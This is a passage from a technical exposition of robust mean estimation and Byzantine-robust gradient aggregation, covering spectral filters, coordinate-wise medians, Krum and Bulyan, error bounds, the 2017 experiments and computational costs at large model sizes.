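6. Multiply each weight by 1 − τᵢ/τₘₐₓ, where τₘₐₓ is the largest score of any vector that still has weight, and return to step 2.

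In the example with d = 100, Λ is 9.9 in the first round. This exceeds the threshold of 9, so the filter continues to step 5. Every outlier has a score of 81, and the honest vectors have an average score of 2. Step 6 sets the outliers' weights to zero and reduces the honest vectors' total weight by about 2.5%. The eigenvalue then falls to about 1 and the filter stops. Its output is 0.025 from the honest mean, compared with 1 for the ordinary mean. The filter's error remains because honest vectors on the side away from the outliers had higher scores and lost more weight.

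Instead of reducing weights, a server can remove vectors at random, each with probability proportional to its score. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) do this with a single random number in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*. They draw Z between 0 and 1 with probability density 2z and remove every vector whose distance from m along v is at least Z times the largest such distance. Each vector's chance of removal is then proportional to its squared distance. For example, a vector at half the largest distance has a one in four chance of removal.

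The filter does not need symmetric data. If no vectors are corrupted and their variance is below the threshold, it stops at its first check and outputs their exact average. By contrast, the coordinate-wise median was off by 0.31 in every coordinate on the previous section's exponential data, even without an attack.

### Why corrupted vectors lose more weight than honest ones

The filter inevitably takes some weight from honest vectors, so its guarantee depends on corrupted vectors losing more. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that they do for random removal under strong contamination when ε is small enough. A simpler version of their argument covers gradual down-weighting and an adversary who only adds vectors, and gives explicit numbers. Suppose ε = 0.1, the threshold is 9, and the honest vectors have variance at most 2 in every direction. The true variance is at most 1 in these units,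 so the bound of 2 leaves room for random fluctuation in the sample.

Let W be the total weight at the start of a round. By the definition of variance, the weighted scores of all the vectors add up to WΛ. The honest vectors' part of this total has two sources.

One source is the honest vectors' scatter around their own average. There are 0.9n honest vectors with variance at most 2, so their scatter contributes at most 1.8n, and reducing weights can only lower this. Suppose the honest vectors have so far lost no more weight than the corrupted ones. The corrupted vectors started with a total weight of 0.1n, so the total loss is at most 0.2n and W is at least 0.8n. The scatter therefore contributes at most 2.25W, which is less than 0.25WΛ because Λ exceeds 9.

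The other source is the gap between the honest average and m. By the variance inequality, the squared gap along v is at most εΛ/(1 − ε), where ε is now the corrupted vectors' current share of the weight. Multiplying by the honest weight, (1 − ε)W, gives εWΛ. Since ε is still at most 0.1, the gap contributes at most 0.1WΛ.

Honest vectors therefore account for at most 35% of the total score. Step 6 removes weight in proportion to score, so at least 65% of the weight it removes comes from corrupted vectors. Honest vectors have therefore still lost less weight than corrupted ones, and the same argument applies in the next round.

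The filter must stop, because every round sets at least one weight to zero and Λ would be at most 2.25 if no corrupted weight were left. Over all the rounds, honest vectors lose at most 0.35/0.65 as much weight as the corrupted ones, or about 5.4% of n. When the filter stops, Λ is at most 9, so the output lies within 1 of the honest vectors' weighted average. The honest vectors' lost weight can move that average by at most 0.36, so the bias is below 1.4 in any number of dimensions. Under bounded variance, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean could have a bias of 3.3 at d = 100 and 330 at d = 1,000,000. On Gaussian data, the coordinate-wise median's worst-case bias at d = 100 was also 1.4, so this guarantee improves on the median only in higher dimensions.

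Random removal satisfies the same inequality only on average, and an unlucky draw can remove many honest vectors. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the expected damage does not grow from round to round, and conclude that the probability of ever removing more than 9εn honest vectors is at most 1/6.

If the server knows that the honest variance is exactly 1 in every direction, it can set the threshold much closer to 1 and get a smaller error, but it must also change the scores. At Λ = 1.5, honest vectors account for at least 0.9/1.5 = 60% of the total score, so the filter above would mostly remove honest weight. Diakonikolas and Kane solve this by keeping only the εn largest scores and setting the rest to zero. Stability limits how much honest vectors can contribute to the scores that remain. On Gaussian data, the highest-scoring tenth of honest vectors contributes about 0.44 to the variance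 of 1, and the highest-scoring hundredth contributes 0.085. A smaller ε therefore allows a threshold closer to 1.

Both versions require a bound σ on the standard deviation of the honest vectors in any direction, because a threshold of 9 makes sense only after the server divides the data by σ. If σ is too low, the filter removes honest vectors, and if it is too high, the filter lets more outliers through.

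Diakonikolas and colleagues' second 2016 method looks for all the weights at once. Each weight may be at most 1/((1 − ε)n), the weights must sum to 1, and the weighted covariance matrix around μ must be close to that of the honest data. The server cannot write down this last condition because μ is unknown. But when a set of weights fails, the top eigenvector gives a linear inequality that the failing weights violate and good weights satisfy. The ellipsoid method, an algorithm for convex problems, can find a solution using only such inequalities. It is slow, and later practical work used the filter.

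### Why one direction is not enough

The direction of largest variance may not be the direction in which the mean has moved. Lai and colleagues point out that an adversary can use a few of its vectors as a decoy, placing them on both sides of the honest mean along one line so that they cancel in the mean but produce a large variance. The adversary places the rest together in a perpendicular direction, where they shift the mean.

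Suppose d = 400, so that honest vectors lie about 20 from their mean. The adversary places 2% of all vectors at +20 and 2% at −20 on the first axis, and 6% at 15 on the second axis. The variance is 16.9 along the first axis and 13.6 along the second. The mean moves by 0.06 × 15 = 0.9, entirely along the second axis. In the first round, a filter scores vectors along the first axis and removes the adversary's vectors there. Those on the second axis score close to zero and keep nearly all their weight, so the mean's error rises slightly to 0.94. In the second round, the variance along the second axis is about 14, and the filter removes the vectors that shifted the mean.

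An adversary can spread its outliers over more than two directions, but this shifts the mean less. If it divides them equally among k perpendicular directions at a fixed distance, the total shift falls by a factor of √k, and the excess variance in each direction falls by a factor of k. Once that excess variance drops below the threshold, the certificate limits the remaining error. The algorithm can still take many rounds, and later work reduced the running time.

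### Halving the dimension

Lai and colleagues use the covariance matrix differently. They look for directions with little excess variance, accept the mean there, and then work on the remaining directions. Their algorithm for Gaussian data has the following steps:

1. Compute the coordinate-wise median a, and give each vector x the weight exp(−‖x − a‖²/s²), where s² is a constant multiple of the trace of Σ.
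2. Compute the weighted covariance matrix and sort its eigenvectors by eigenvalue.
3. In the half of the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, accept the weighted mean.
4. Project all the vectors onto the other half and start again there, with half as many dimensions.
5. When one dimension is left, take the median.

The weights in step 1 limit how much variance an outlier can add. A vector's weight multiplied by its squared distance from a is at most s²/e, however far away the vector is. For isotropic data with variance 1, the trace is d, so the corrupted vectors together can add at most order εd to the total variance. The coordinate-wise median may be wrong by order ε√d, but this is small compared with the uncorrupted vectors' distance of √d, so the median is accurate enough to centre the weights.

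Step 3 relies on this limit. If the corrupted vectors add at most order εd of variance in total, they can add more than order ε in at most half of the d directions. In the half with the smallest eigenvalues, the excess variance is at most order ε, so the variance inequality limits the shift of the mean to order √(ε·ε) = ε.

In the first example of this section, the attack adds 9 to the variance in one of 100 directions. That direction is always in the upper half by variance, so the algorithm keeps it at each halving, from 100 dimensions to 50, 25 and so on, until it is the only one left. In that one dimension, the outliers can shift the median by only 0.14.

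Each halving adds an error of order ε. The errors from different halvings lie in orthogonal subspaces, so their squares add. There are about log₂ d halvings, so the total error is of order ε√log d. With a billion coordinates, there are 30 halvings and the factor √log₂ d is about 5.5, compared with 31,600 for √d.

The method is less accurate when the honest variances are unequal and unknown. If the honest variance is 0.1 in one direction and 1 in the others, outliers could raise the smaller variance to 1 without making that direction look unusual. Lai and colleagues prove an error of order √(ε·log d) times the square root of the operator norm in this case. Their method also covers some non-Gaussian distributions. If fourth moments are bounded and the data are isotropic, the error is of order ε^(3/4)·√log d, and they show that no method can do better than ε^(3/4). For such data they replace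 the smooth weights with a cut-off, keeping only the vectors inside a ball just large enough to hold about a fraction 1 − ε of them.

### Errors and sample sizes

The table lists the guarantees from 2016 and the years just after. Errors are distances to the true mean, given to order of magnitude. Sample sizes omit constants and logarithmic factors, and the last column evaluates them at d = 100 and ε = 0.1.

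| Honest vectors | Source | Error | Vectors needed | At d = 100, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance known to be the identity, tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | Diakonikolas and colleagues | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² | 10,000 |
| Identity covariance, bounded fourth moments | Diakonikolas and Kane | ε^(3/4) | d/ε^(3/2) | 3,200 |
| Covariance unknown, variance at most σ² in every direction | Diakonikolas and colleagues | σ√ε | d/ε | 1,000 |
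| Gaussian, covariance unknown | Diakonikolas and colleagues | ε·√(operator norm), times a power of log(1/ε) | d²/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| Isotropic Gaussian | Lai and colleagues | ε√log d | d/ε² | 10,000 |
| Gaussian, covariance unknown | Lai and colleagues | √(ε·log d)·√(operator norm) | d/ε | 1,000 |

The errors in the first and third rows match the one-dimensional limits for the same kinds of data, without the factor √d. Ignoring constant factors, the error at ε = 0.01 is about 0.02 when the covariance matrix is known and has equal variances, and 0.1 when only a bound on the variance is known. For a Gaussian with unknown covariance, the server can first estimate the covariance matrix robustly and then rescale the data, but the number of vectors needed grows with d² because the matrix has about d²/2 distinct entries.

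A sample of order d/ε² reduces the sampling error √(d/n) to ε. At d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 vectors, with a sampling error of 0.1 and a contamination error of about 0.15. A hundred times as many vectors would reduce the sampling error to 0.01 but leave the contamination error unchanged. With bounded variance, the contamination error is of order √ε, so d/ε vectors are enough to reduce the sampling error to the same level.

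The sample must also be large enough for the eigenvalue test to work. Random fluctuation raises the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance of n honest Gaussian vectors from 1 to about (1 + √(d/n))². For d = 100, this is 1.21 with 10,000 vectors, 1.7 with 1,000 and 4 with 100. The server must set its threshold above this level, so the adversary can add some variance without being detected. For a billion coordinates and ε = 0.1, d/ε² is 100 billion vectors, so none of these guarantees covers a round with a hundred clients.

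The first version of the 2016 paper required larger samples. For a Gaussian with unknown covariance, its analysis required on the order of d³/ε² vectors, or 100 million in the table's example. A year later, the same group reduced this to order d²/ε² by requiring a weaker condition on the tails of the honest sample.

### The experiments of 2017

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on a laptop with 8 GB of memory and presented the results at a machine-learning conference in 2017. In the main experiment, they set ε = 0.1 and varied d from 100 to 400 in steps of 50. They used n = 10d/ε² vectors, which is 100,000 at d = 100 and 400,000 at d = 400. Because n grew in proportion to d, the sampling error stayed at about 0.033. The uncorrupted vectors were Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of 1 in every coordinate.

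Half of the corrupted vectors had 0 or 1 in each coordinate, with equal probability. The other half had 0 or 12 in the first coordinate, −2 or 0 in the second, and 0 in all the others. Most of the corrupted vectors were no farther from the true mean than uncorrupted ones were, so a check on distance would remove few of them. Their average was too low in nearly every coordinate, so they shifted the ordinary mean by about 0.8 at d = 100 and 1.5 at d = 400.

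The experiment compared six estimators: the filter, Lai and colleagues' algorithm run with their code, the ordinary mean, the mean after discarding distant vectors, the geometric median, and RANSAC, which repeatedly fits small random subsets and keeps the best fit. Each was scored by its error minus the error of the honest vectors' average. This excess error grew with d for the last four estimators, as the theory predicts. It was much smaller for Lai and colleagues' algorithm and smaller still for the filter, whose error was almost identical to that of the honest average.

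Diakonikolas and colleagues tried other kinds of noise and saw the same pattern, but the reported noise was not hard for a filter to detect. It raises the variance along the direction of the shift to about 7.7 at d = 100 and 25 at d = 400, compared with 1 for uncorrupted vectors. An adversary who knew the threshold would keep the variance just below it and move the mean as far as the certificate allows. The results show that the filter works against outliers designed to look ordinary individually, but they are weaker evidence about its worst-case performance.

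The program they tested also differed from the one in the proofs. A direct implementation removed no outliers in many realistic settings because its thresholds were too conservative. They replaced the fixed cut-off with a search for one that removes a fraction between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the vectors, and measured distances along v from the median instead of the mean. The search requires a good estimate of ε, which a server may not have.

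A second experiment estimated the covariance matrix, with ε = 0.05, d from 10 to 100 and n = 200d. In the higher dimensions, the filter's excess error was of order 0.0001, while that of Lai and colleagues' algorithm was between 0.1 and 2. Memory limited the dimension and the number of vectors because the method works with products of pairs of coordinates. These experiments handled larger tables than the regression problem Huber had described in 1997, though they estimated only means and covariances.

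The last test used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, reduced to 20 coordinates. An earlier study had found that plotting such data along its two directions of largest variance roughly reproduces a map of Europe. When Diakonikolas and colleagues added corrupted points, the map was no longer recognisable, and discarding distant points did not restore it. The filter largely restored the map but also removed some of the real data, especially from people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey, and the researchers thought it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers in a mostly Western European sample.

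Honest clients with unusual data face the same risk. In the earlier example, 80 honest clients send the zero vector and 20 send (1, 1, …, 1). The variance along the diagonal is 0.16d, which is 16 at d = 100. A filter with a threshold of 9 gives all 20 zero weight in its first round and outputs the zero vector. The bias is 0.2√d, the same as the geometric median's. The filter's guarantee does not rule this out, because it assumes a bound on variance that these honest vectors exceed.

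## 2017 to 2018: coordinate-wise rules enter distributed training

The 2016 estimators compute one mean from one collection of vectors, but training a model requires a new mean in every round, and each round starts from the result of the last. In distributed gradient descent, the simplest version, each client's update is the gradient of the loss on its own data at the current parameters w. The server combines the gradients and moves w a step in the opposite direction, since the gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

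Computer scientists use "Byzantine" to describe a client that may send anything, after a 1982 paper by Lamport and colleagues on unreliable computers. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that no linear combination of the clients' gradients tolerates even one such client. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean were the replacements for the mean that took the least computation.

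### Optimal in clients and samples, but not in dimension

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurately gradient descent learns with either rule. In their setting, each of the n clients holds k training examples, all from the same distribution, so there are N = nk examples in total. An honest client's gradient is an average over k examples, so its standard deviation is 1/√k of that of a single example's gradient. The median of the clients' gradients is therefore a median of means, with clients as the groups. This grouping does not reduce robustness, because the adversary already controls whole clients.

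For the median, they assume that the trace of the covariance matrix of one example's gradient is at most V², and that no coordinate has an absolute skewness above S. Absolute skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean divided by the cubed standard deviation, and it is about 1.6 for a Gaussian. For the trimmed mean they need more: every coordinate of the gradient must have tails no heavier than an exponential distribution's, with scale v. The server must also choose a trimming share β that is at least ε. With high probability, the distance between the aggregated gradient and the true one is then at most, up to constants and smaller terms,

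- median: (V/√k)·(ε + √(dℓ/n) + S/√k);
- trimmed mean: vd·√ℓ·(β/√k + 1/√N).

Here ℓ is a logarithm that depends on N, the size of the parameter space and the smoothness of the loss.

The median's bound also depends on d through V, which usually grows with d. Yin and colleagues give the example of linear regression with features of +1 or −1 and noise of standard deviation σ, where the trace is (d − 1)·‖w − w*‖² + dσ² and w* is the best parameter vector. At w*, V is σ√d. With σ and v set to 1, β of order ε, and the logarithms and skewness term omitted, the rates compare as follows.

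| Rule | Error from corruption | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | ε√d/√k | d/√N |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | εd/√k | d/√N |
| Lower bound for any rule, Gaussian data | ε/√k | √d/√N |

The √d in the median's corruption term comes from an attack on every coordinate at once, while the extra √d in its sampling term comes from the proof. The clients reuse the same data in every round, so w depends on those data and the bound must hold for all w simultaneously. The proof therefore covers the parameter space with a grid whose size grows exponentially with d, and the logarithm of that size enters the bound. For a single fixed w, the same argument gives a sampling error of about √(d·log d/N). The grid also inflates the trimmed mean's corruption term, because the proof has to bound the extreme honest values at every w. On Gaussian data the attack itself adds an error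 of only order √d to the trimmed mean, so the second √d in that term may be an artefact of the proof.

Yin and colleagues nevertheless call both rates order-optimal for strongly convex losses (for the median, when k is at least of order n). Their notation drops every factor that does not depend on ε, n or k, so d disappears from both the upper and lower bounds. The claim is about how fast the error falls as clients and examples are added. With d = 1 million, ε = 0.1 and k = 10,000, the lower bound's corruption term is 0.001 and the median's is 1. Quadrupling the number of examples per client halves both terms, so the median's is still 1,000 times larger. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on d may not be optimal and leave the question to future work.

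Its theorem for the median also requires ε + √(dℓ/n) + 0.47·S/√k to be below one half, where n is roughly the number of honest clients. Even with no corruption, this requires more than 4dℓ clients, or over four million for a model with a million parameters. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its bound is of little use when d is much larger than √N.

The experiments were far from meeting that condition, but the rules still worked. Yin and colleagues trained a logistic regression with about 7,850 parameters on images of handwritten digits split among 40 clients. Two clients had reversed labels, with 0 marked as 9, 1 as 8 and so on. Without the attack, averaging reached 88.0% test accuracy. With it, averaging reached 76.8%, the median 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. For a small neural network with one corrupted client in ten, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 77.3% under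 averaging, 87.4% under the median and 90.7% under the trimmed mean. However, reversed labels are a mild test of dimension dependence because they aren't designed to shift every coordinate as far as possible.

### How an aggregator's error becomes a floor on training

An adversary can prevent later rounds from correcting an error by causing a similar one every round. Training then stalls at a distance from the best model that is proportional to the error.

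Let F be the loss averaged over the whole data distribution, with its minimum at w*. Assume that F is strongly convex, with curvature at least c > 0 in every direction, and that its curvature never exceeds L. In round t, the server uses an aggregated gradient gₜ within Δ of the true gradient ∇F(wₜ) and steps to wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − gₜ/L.

Consider first a step with the exact gradient. Expanding the square gives

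‖w − ∇F(w)/L − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² − (2/L)·∇F(w)·(w − w*) + ‖∇F(w)‖²/L².

A standard inequality for functions of this kind bounds the middle term:

∇F(w)·(w − w*) ≥ cL/(L + c)·‖w − w*‖² + ‖∇F(w)‖²/(L + c).

After substitution, the terms in ‖∇F(w)‖² add up to zero or less because c is at most L, so the squared distance to w* after an exact step is at most (1 − 2c/(L + c))·‖w − w*‖². Taking the square root shows that the step multiplies the distance to w* by at most ρ = 1 − c/(L + c), which is below 1.

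The aggregator's error shifts the result of the step by at most Δ/L, so

‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖ ≤ ρ·‖wₜ − w*‖ + Δ/L.

Applying this t times gives

‖wₜ − w*‖ ≤ ρᵗ·‖w₀ − w*‖ + (Δ/L)·(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) ≤ ρᵗ·‖w₀ − w*‖ + 2Δ/c,

because the series sums to (L + c)/c, which is at most 2L/c. The first term vanishes as training goes on and the second does not.

A better proof could not remove this floor. If F(w) = (c/2)·‖w − w*‖² and the gradient error is the same vector e of length Δ in every round, the model converges to the point where ∇F(w) = −e, at distance Δ/c from w*. A smaller step size does not move that point, because small steps average out random errors that change from round to round but not an error that always has the same direction.

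With Gaussian gradients of variance 1, 100 examples per client and a tenth of the clients corrupted, the coordinate-wise median's error Δ can reach 0.14·√(d/100). At that error, with c = 1, the model stalls at a distance of 0.14 from the optimum when d = 100 and 14 when d = 1 million. The excess loss where it stalls is Δ²/(2c), which grows in proportion to d.

The guarantee is weaker for neural networks because their losses are not strongly convex. A step of size 1/L changes the loss by at most (Δ² − ‖∇F(w)‖²)/(2L), so the loss is guaranteed to fall only while the norm of the true gradient exceeds Δ. Yin and colleagues show that training reaches a point where this norm is at most √2·Δ. If Δ grows as √d, the model at that point may be poor.

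### Krum, and a large change in one coordinate

Krum, Blanchard and colleagues' replacement for the mean, compares whole vectors. If q = εn clients are corrupted, Krum adds up each vector's squared distances to its n − q − 2 nearest neighbours and outputs the vector with the smallest total. It needs n ≥ 2q + 3. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault found in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) that distance-based rules give an adversary leeway that grows as √d.

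Krum can select a corrupted vector because honest vectors in high dimensions are far apart. If honest vectors have variance 1 in each of d coordinates, the squared distance between two of them is about 2d, or 2 million when d is 1 million. Suppose a corrupted vector equals the honest average except in one coordinate, where it is off by 900. Its squared distance to a typical honest vector is about 1,000,000 + 900² = 1.81 million. It is closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another, so Krum selects it, and the result is off by 900 standard deviations in that coordinate. The largest error an attacker can introduce this way is about √d, or 1,000 standard deviations in this example.

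Euclidean distance does not reveal the problem, because any honest vector that Krum might select is also about √d from the honest average. But an honest vector's error is spread over all the coordinates and changes between rounds, while the adversary can put the whole error into one parameter of its choice in every round. On a non-convex loss, this can steer training to a useless model. A coordinate-wise median is not vulnerable to this attack, because it limits the shift in each coordinate separately.

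El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a remedy, Bulyan, that combines the two kinds of rule. It first applies Krum (or a similar rule) repeatedly to select n − 2q vectors. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the n − 4q selected values closest to their median, so a value far outside the honest range in one coordinate has no effect. They state that the attacker's leeway in each coordinate falls to order 1/√d, which fits a scaling where a whole honest vector lies at distance 1 from the mean and each coordinate has standard deviation 1/√d. Errors of that size in all d coordinates would still add up to order 1. Bulyan therefore prevents the attack concentrated in one coordinate, but its worst-case bias still grows as √d relative to the standard deviation of one coordinate.

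Bulyan also needs more honest clients, with n ≥ 4q + 3 when q of the n clients are corrupted. Among 100 clients, Krum's condition allows 48 corrupted ones and Bulyan's allows 24. With 24 corrupted, Bulyan averages only four values in each coordinate, so it loses most of the benefit of having 100 clients.

Later work, beginning with *A Little Is Enough* (2019), found that attackers can evade trimmed means, Krum and Bulyan by coordinating small shifts that stay within the spread of honest workers' updates.

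### An early filter inside the training loop

The geometric median was used in distributed training before coordinate-wise rules were. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) introduced Byzantine Gradient Descent, which averages gradients within groups and takes the geometric median of the group averages. Its final error is of order √(dq/N), compared with √(d/N) for the best method without an adversary. *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning* (Su and Xu, 2018) replaced the geometric median with a form of Steinhardt and colleagues' spectral filter.

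This version measures each vector's distance from a weighted average of the other vectors, chosen separately for each vector. It drops a vector once its weight falls to one half and outputs the plain average of the rest. If the variance is bounded and ε is at most 1/4, its bias is of order σ√ε, like the earlier filter's.

For a strongly convex loss, Su and Xu prove that the parameters end up within order

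√(q/N) + √(d/N)

of the optimum, after a number of rounds proportional to log N. Since q/N = ε/k, the first term does not depend on d. The second is the unavoidable sampling error, and it dominates whenever q is below d. The adversary may choose a different set of clients in each round, so the result does not rely on identifying the corrupted ones and excluding them.

The theorem requires N to be at least of order d²·log⁸(Nd). With a constant of 1 and natural logarithms, that is more than 10¹⁷ examples for 100 parameters. Most of this comes from the logarithm, but d² alone is a trillion at a million parameters. Su and Xu show that the d² is unavoidable for this kind of proof if gradients change with w in a heavy-tailed way, as they do in linear regression. If the changes have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, order d examples are enough. Both requirements apply to the number of examples,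 so a hundred clients could meet them if each held enough data, whereas Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median requires more clients than parameters.

A filter can work with fewer clients than parameters, but it must tolerate more variance among the honest gradients. For Gaussian gradients, measured in units of one client's standard deviation in one coordinate, random fluctuation alone raises their largest variance in any direction to order d/n, so the filter's bias can reach order √(εd/n). This bias still grows as √d and matches the unavoidable shift that Iverson and colleagues later proved. It is absent from Su and Xu's rate only because the sampling error, √(d/n) in these units, is larger.

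This limits how much the filter gains in practice. The next table uses the same units, with d = 1 million and ε = 0.1, and ignores constants and logarithms. The median's figure is its rate at a fixed w, √d·(ε + 1/√n), and the filter's is √ε + √(d/n).

| Clients n | Coordinate-wise median | Filter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 110 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 million | 101 | 1.3 | 77 |

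With a hundred clients, sampling error obscures most of the filter's advantage over the median. The median compares less well if clients draw fresh data each round, because sampling error averages out over training but the bias introduced by the adversary does not.

### The case for working coordinate by coordinate

Yin and colleagues' follow-up, *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), acknowledges that the coordinate-wise rules depend on d in a suboptimal way but keeps them among its options as "conceptually simple and computationally fast". Their speed matters most for large models. With n = 100 clients and d = 10⁹ parameters, a server using these rules handles about 10¹¹ numbers once. Krum's running time is of order n²(d + log n), about a hundred times as much. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy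 Guarantees* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a running time of order εn²d³ for the filter it analyses, or 10³⁰ steps in the same case, though other implementations are much faster.

Each coordinate can also be processed independently, so a thousand machines can each take a million coordinates without exchanging anything until the end. Each machine needs only 100 numbers in memory at a time. Krum and the filters, by contrast, need distances or projections that involve whole vectors.

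The variance bound that filters require changes during training. In the regression example with σ = 1, the variance of one coordinate of the gradient is about 101 when w is 10 away from the optimum, and 1 at the optimum. A threshold set for the start of training would be about a hundred times too loose at the end. Su and Xu point out that the right value may depend on the unknown optimum, and offer a stopping rule that needs only ε. The median needs neither the variance bound nor ε, while the trimmed mean needs an upper limit on ε. Both rules also adapt to each coordinate's scale, which helps when some layers of a network have much larger gradients than others.

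The coordinate-wise rules also tolerate more corruption. As long as fewer than half of the vectors are corrupted, each coordinate of the median lies between two honest values, whatever the distribution. Zhu and colleagues list a breakdown point of one half for the median, the trimmed mean and one version of the filter, but the versions of the filter with the best error rates break down well below one half. Su and Xu's guarantee covers corruption of only up to a quarter of the vectors. Tolerance here means only that the error stays bounded, and it can still be large when ε is close to one half.

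Researchers still study these rules. De Juan and Mazuelas's 2025 comparison includes the trimmed mean for single numbers, which is the form applied to each coordinate. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) studies MultiKrum, a variant of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring vectors. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) uses MultiKrum by default and acknowledges that it is vulnerable to attacks concentrated in a few coordinates. It names Bulyan as the remedy. Bulyan's second step is coordinate-wise, and the method needs more than four times as many clients as corrupted ones.

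## 2017 to 2020: running time, memory and the limits of fast algorithms

Zhu and colleagues' bound gives 10³⁰ steps for a hundred clients and a billion parameters. If every filter took that many steps, a server training a large model would have to use coordinate-wise rules. Diakonikolas and colleagues, who ran the 2017 experiments, called the running times and sample sizes of the first polynomial-time methods "prohibitively large for high-dimensional applications".

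Most of that running time is avoidable. A filter's running time is the time per round multiplied by the number of rounds. Within a round, computing the mean, the scores and the new weights takes order nd steps, about the same as reading the data. The slowest step is finding the top eigenvector, the direction of largest variance.

### Four ways to find the direction of largest variance

The figures below are calculations that assume n = 100, d = 1 billion and 32-bit (4-byte) numbers. The received vectors then contain 10¹¹ numbers and occupy 400 gigabytes.

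The textbook method builds the covariance matrix and decomposes it. The matrix has d² = 10¹⁸ entries, so it takes up 4 exabytes, ten million times as much as the data. Building it requires nd² = 10²⁰ multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each), and decomposing it requires on the order of d³ = 10²⁷.

Power iteration finds the top eigenvector without forming Σ. It starts with a random vector v, then repeatedly replaces v with Σv and rescales it to length 1. Each step multiplies the part of v along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates. To compute Σv, the server takes the inner product of v with each of the n centred vectors, then adds up those vectors weighted by their inner products. Each step therefore takes about 2nd = 2 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds.

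Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, give order (log d)/η as the number of steps needed to find a direction whose variance is within a fraction η of the largest. A filter can work with a rough answer, such as η = 1/8, which takes about 166 steps at a billion coordinates if the constant is 1. Starting from a random combination of the received vectors reduces this to about 37, because the top eigenvector lies in their span, so log n replaces log d.

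With few clients, the server can instead compute the inner product of every pair of vectors once and run the whole filter on those numbers. Let G be the n by n matrix with entries Gᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ. Scale the weights so that they sum to 1, and let m = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ be the weighted mean. The inner products of the centred vectors follow from G:

Kᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − m)·(xⱼ − m) = Gᵢⱼ − (Gw)ᵢ − (Gw)ⱼ + wᵀGw.

Let Y be the d by n matrix whose columns are √wᵢ·(xᵢ − m). The weighted covariance matrix is YYᵀ, which is too large to store. The matrix B = YᵀY is only n by n, and its entries are √(wᵢwⱼ)·Kᵢⱼ. If u is a unit eigenvector of B with eigenvalue Λ > 0, then

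YYᵀ(Yu) = Y(Bu) = Λ·Yu,

so Yu is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the same eigenvalue. Its length is √Λ, and v = Yu/√Λ is the unit vector that the filter needs. The server never has to compute v, because the filter uses it only for the scores. The i-th entry of Yᵀv is √wᵢ·(xᵢ − m)·v, and Yᵀv = Bu/√Λ = √Λ·u, so the score of vector i is

τᵢ = (v·(xᵢ − m))² = Λuᵢ²/wᵢ.

Suppose ten clients send vectors of squared length 100. The eight honest vectors are perpendicular to one another, as random vectors in high dimension nearly are. The two corrupted vectors are identical and perpendicular to all the honest ones. G has 100 on the diagonal and in the two off-diagonal entries for the corrupted pair, and zeros elsewhere. With equal weights, the formulas give Λ = 18, a score of 72 for each corrupted vector and 4.5 for each honest one. A round of down-weighting removes both corrupted vectors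 and reduces each honest vector's weight by 6.25%. Λ falls to 12.5, so a filter with a threshold between 12.5 and 18 stops there. Once G has been computed, none of these steps uses the original coordinates.

Computing G takes n²d = 10¹³ multiply-adds, or half that if the server uses its symmetry. G occupies 40 kilobytes, and each round then takes only about n³ = 10⁶ operations. At the end, the server reads the data once more to compute the weighted mean. Rounding error can be a problem when all the updates share a large common part, because the formula for K subtracts large, nearly equal numbers. Subtracting the coordinate-wise median from every vector beforehand removes most of that part.

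A fourth option is a random sketch, which replaces each vector with k sums of its coordinates, with a random sign on each coordinate in each sum. The square of each sum equals the vector's squared length on average, and the mean of the k squares is typically off by a fraction √(2/k), or 10% for k = 200. Computing 200 sums for each vector takes knd = 2 × 10¹³ multiply-adds, twice as many as the exact inner products, so this sketch saves no computation with a hundred clients. A sparse sketch, which adds each coordinate to only one of the k sums, takes only nd operations.

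The table compares the four methods on hardware that does 10 trillion multiply-adds a second.

| Method | Memory beyond the data | Multiply-adds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance matrix | 4 exabytes | 10²⁰ to build, 10²⁷ to decompose | 3 million years |
| Power iteration, 37 steps | 4 gigabytes | 7 × 10¹² per round | 0.7 seconds per round |
| Inner products | 40 kilobytes | 10¹³ once, then 10⁶ per round | 1 second |
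| Random sketch, k = 200 | 80 kilobytes | 2 × 10¹³ once | 2 seconds |

Reading the data may take longer than the computation. At 100 gigabytes a second, one pass over 400 gigabytes takes 4 seconds. Power iteration needs at least one pass per step, which adds up to about two and a half minutes per round, while the inner products need only one pass.

Each inner product is a sum over coordinates, so the work also divides easily among machines. Each machine can compute a 100 by 100 table for its share of the coordinates, and adding these tables gives all the inner products. A filter therefore gains much of the parallelism that was an advantage of coordinate-wise rules. It then takes about as much arithmetic as Krum, whose pairwise distances can also be computed from G.

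The advantage reverses when vectors outnumber coordinates. The largest 2017 experiment had d = 400 and n = 400,000. Its covariance matrix has 160,000 entries and takes 640 kilobytes, whereas the matrix of inner products would take 640 gigabytes.

### How many rounds a filter needs

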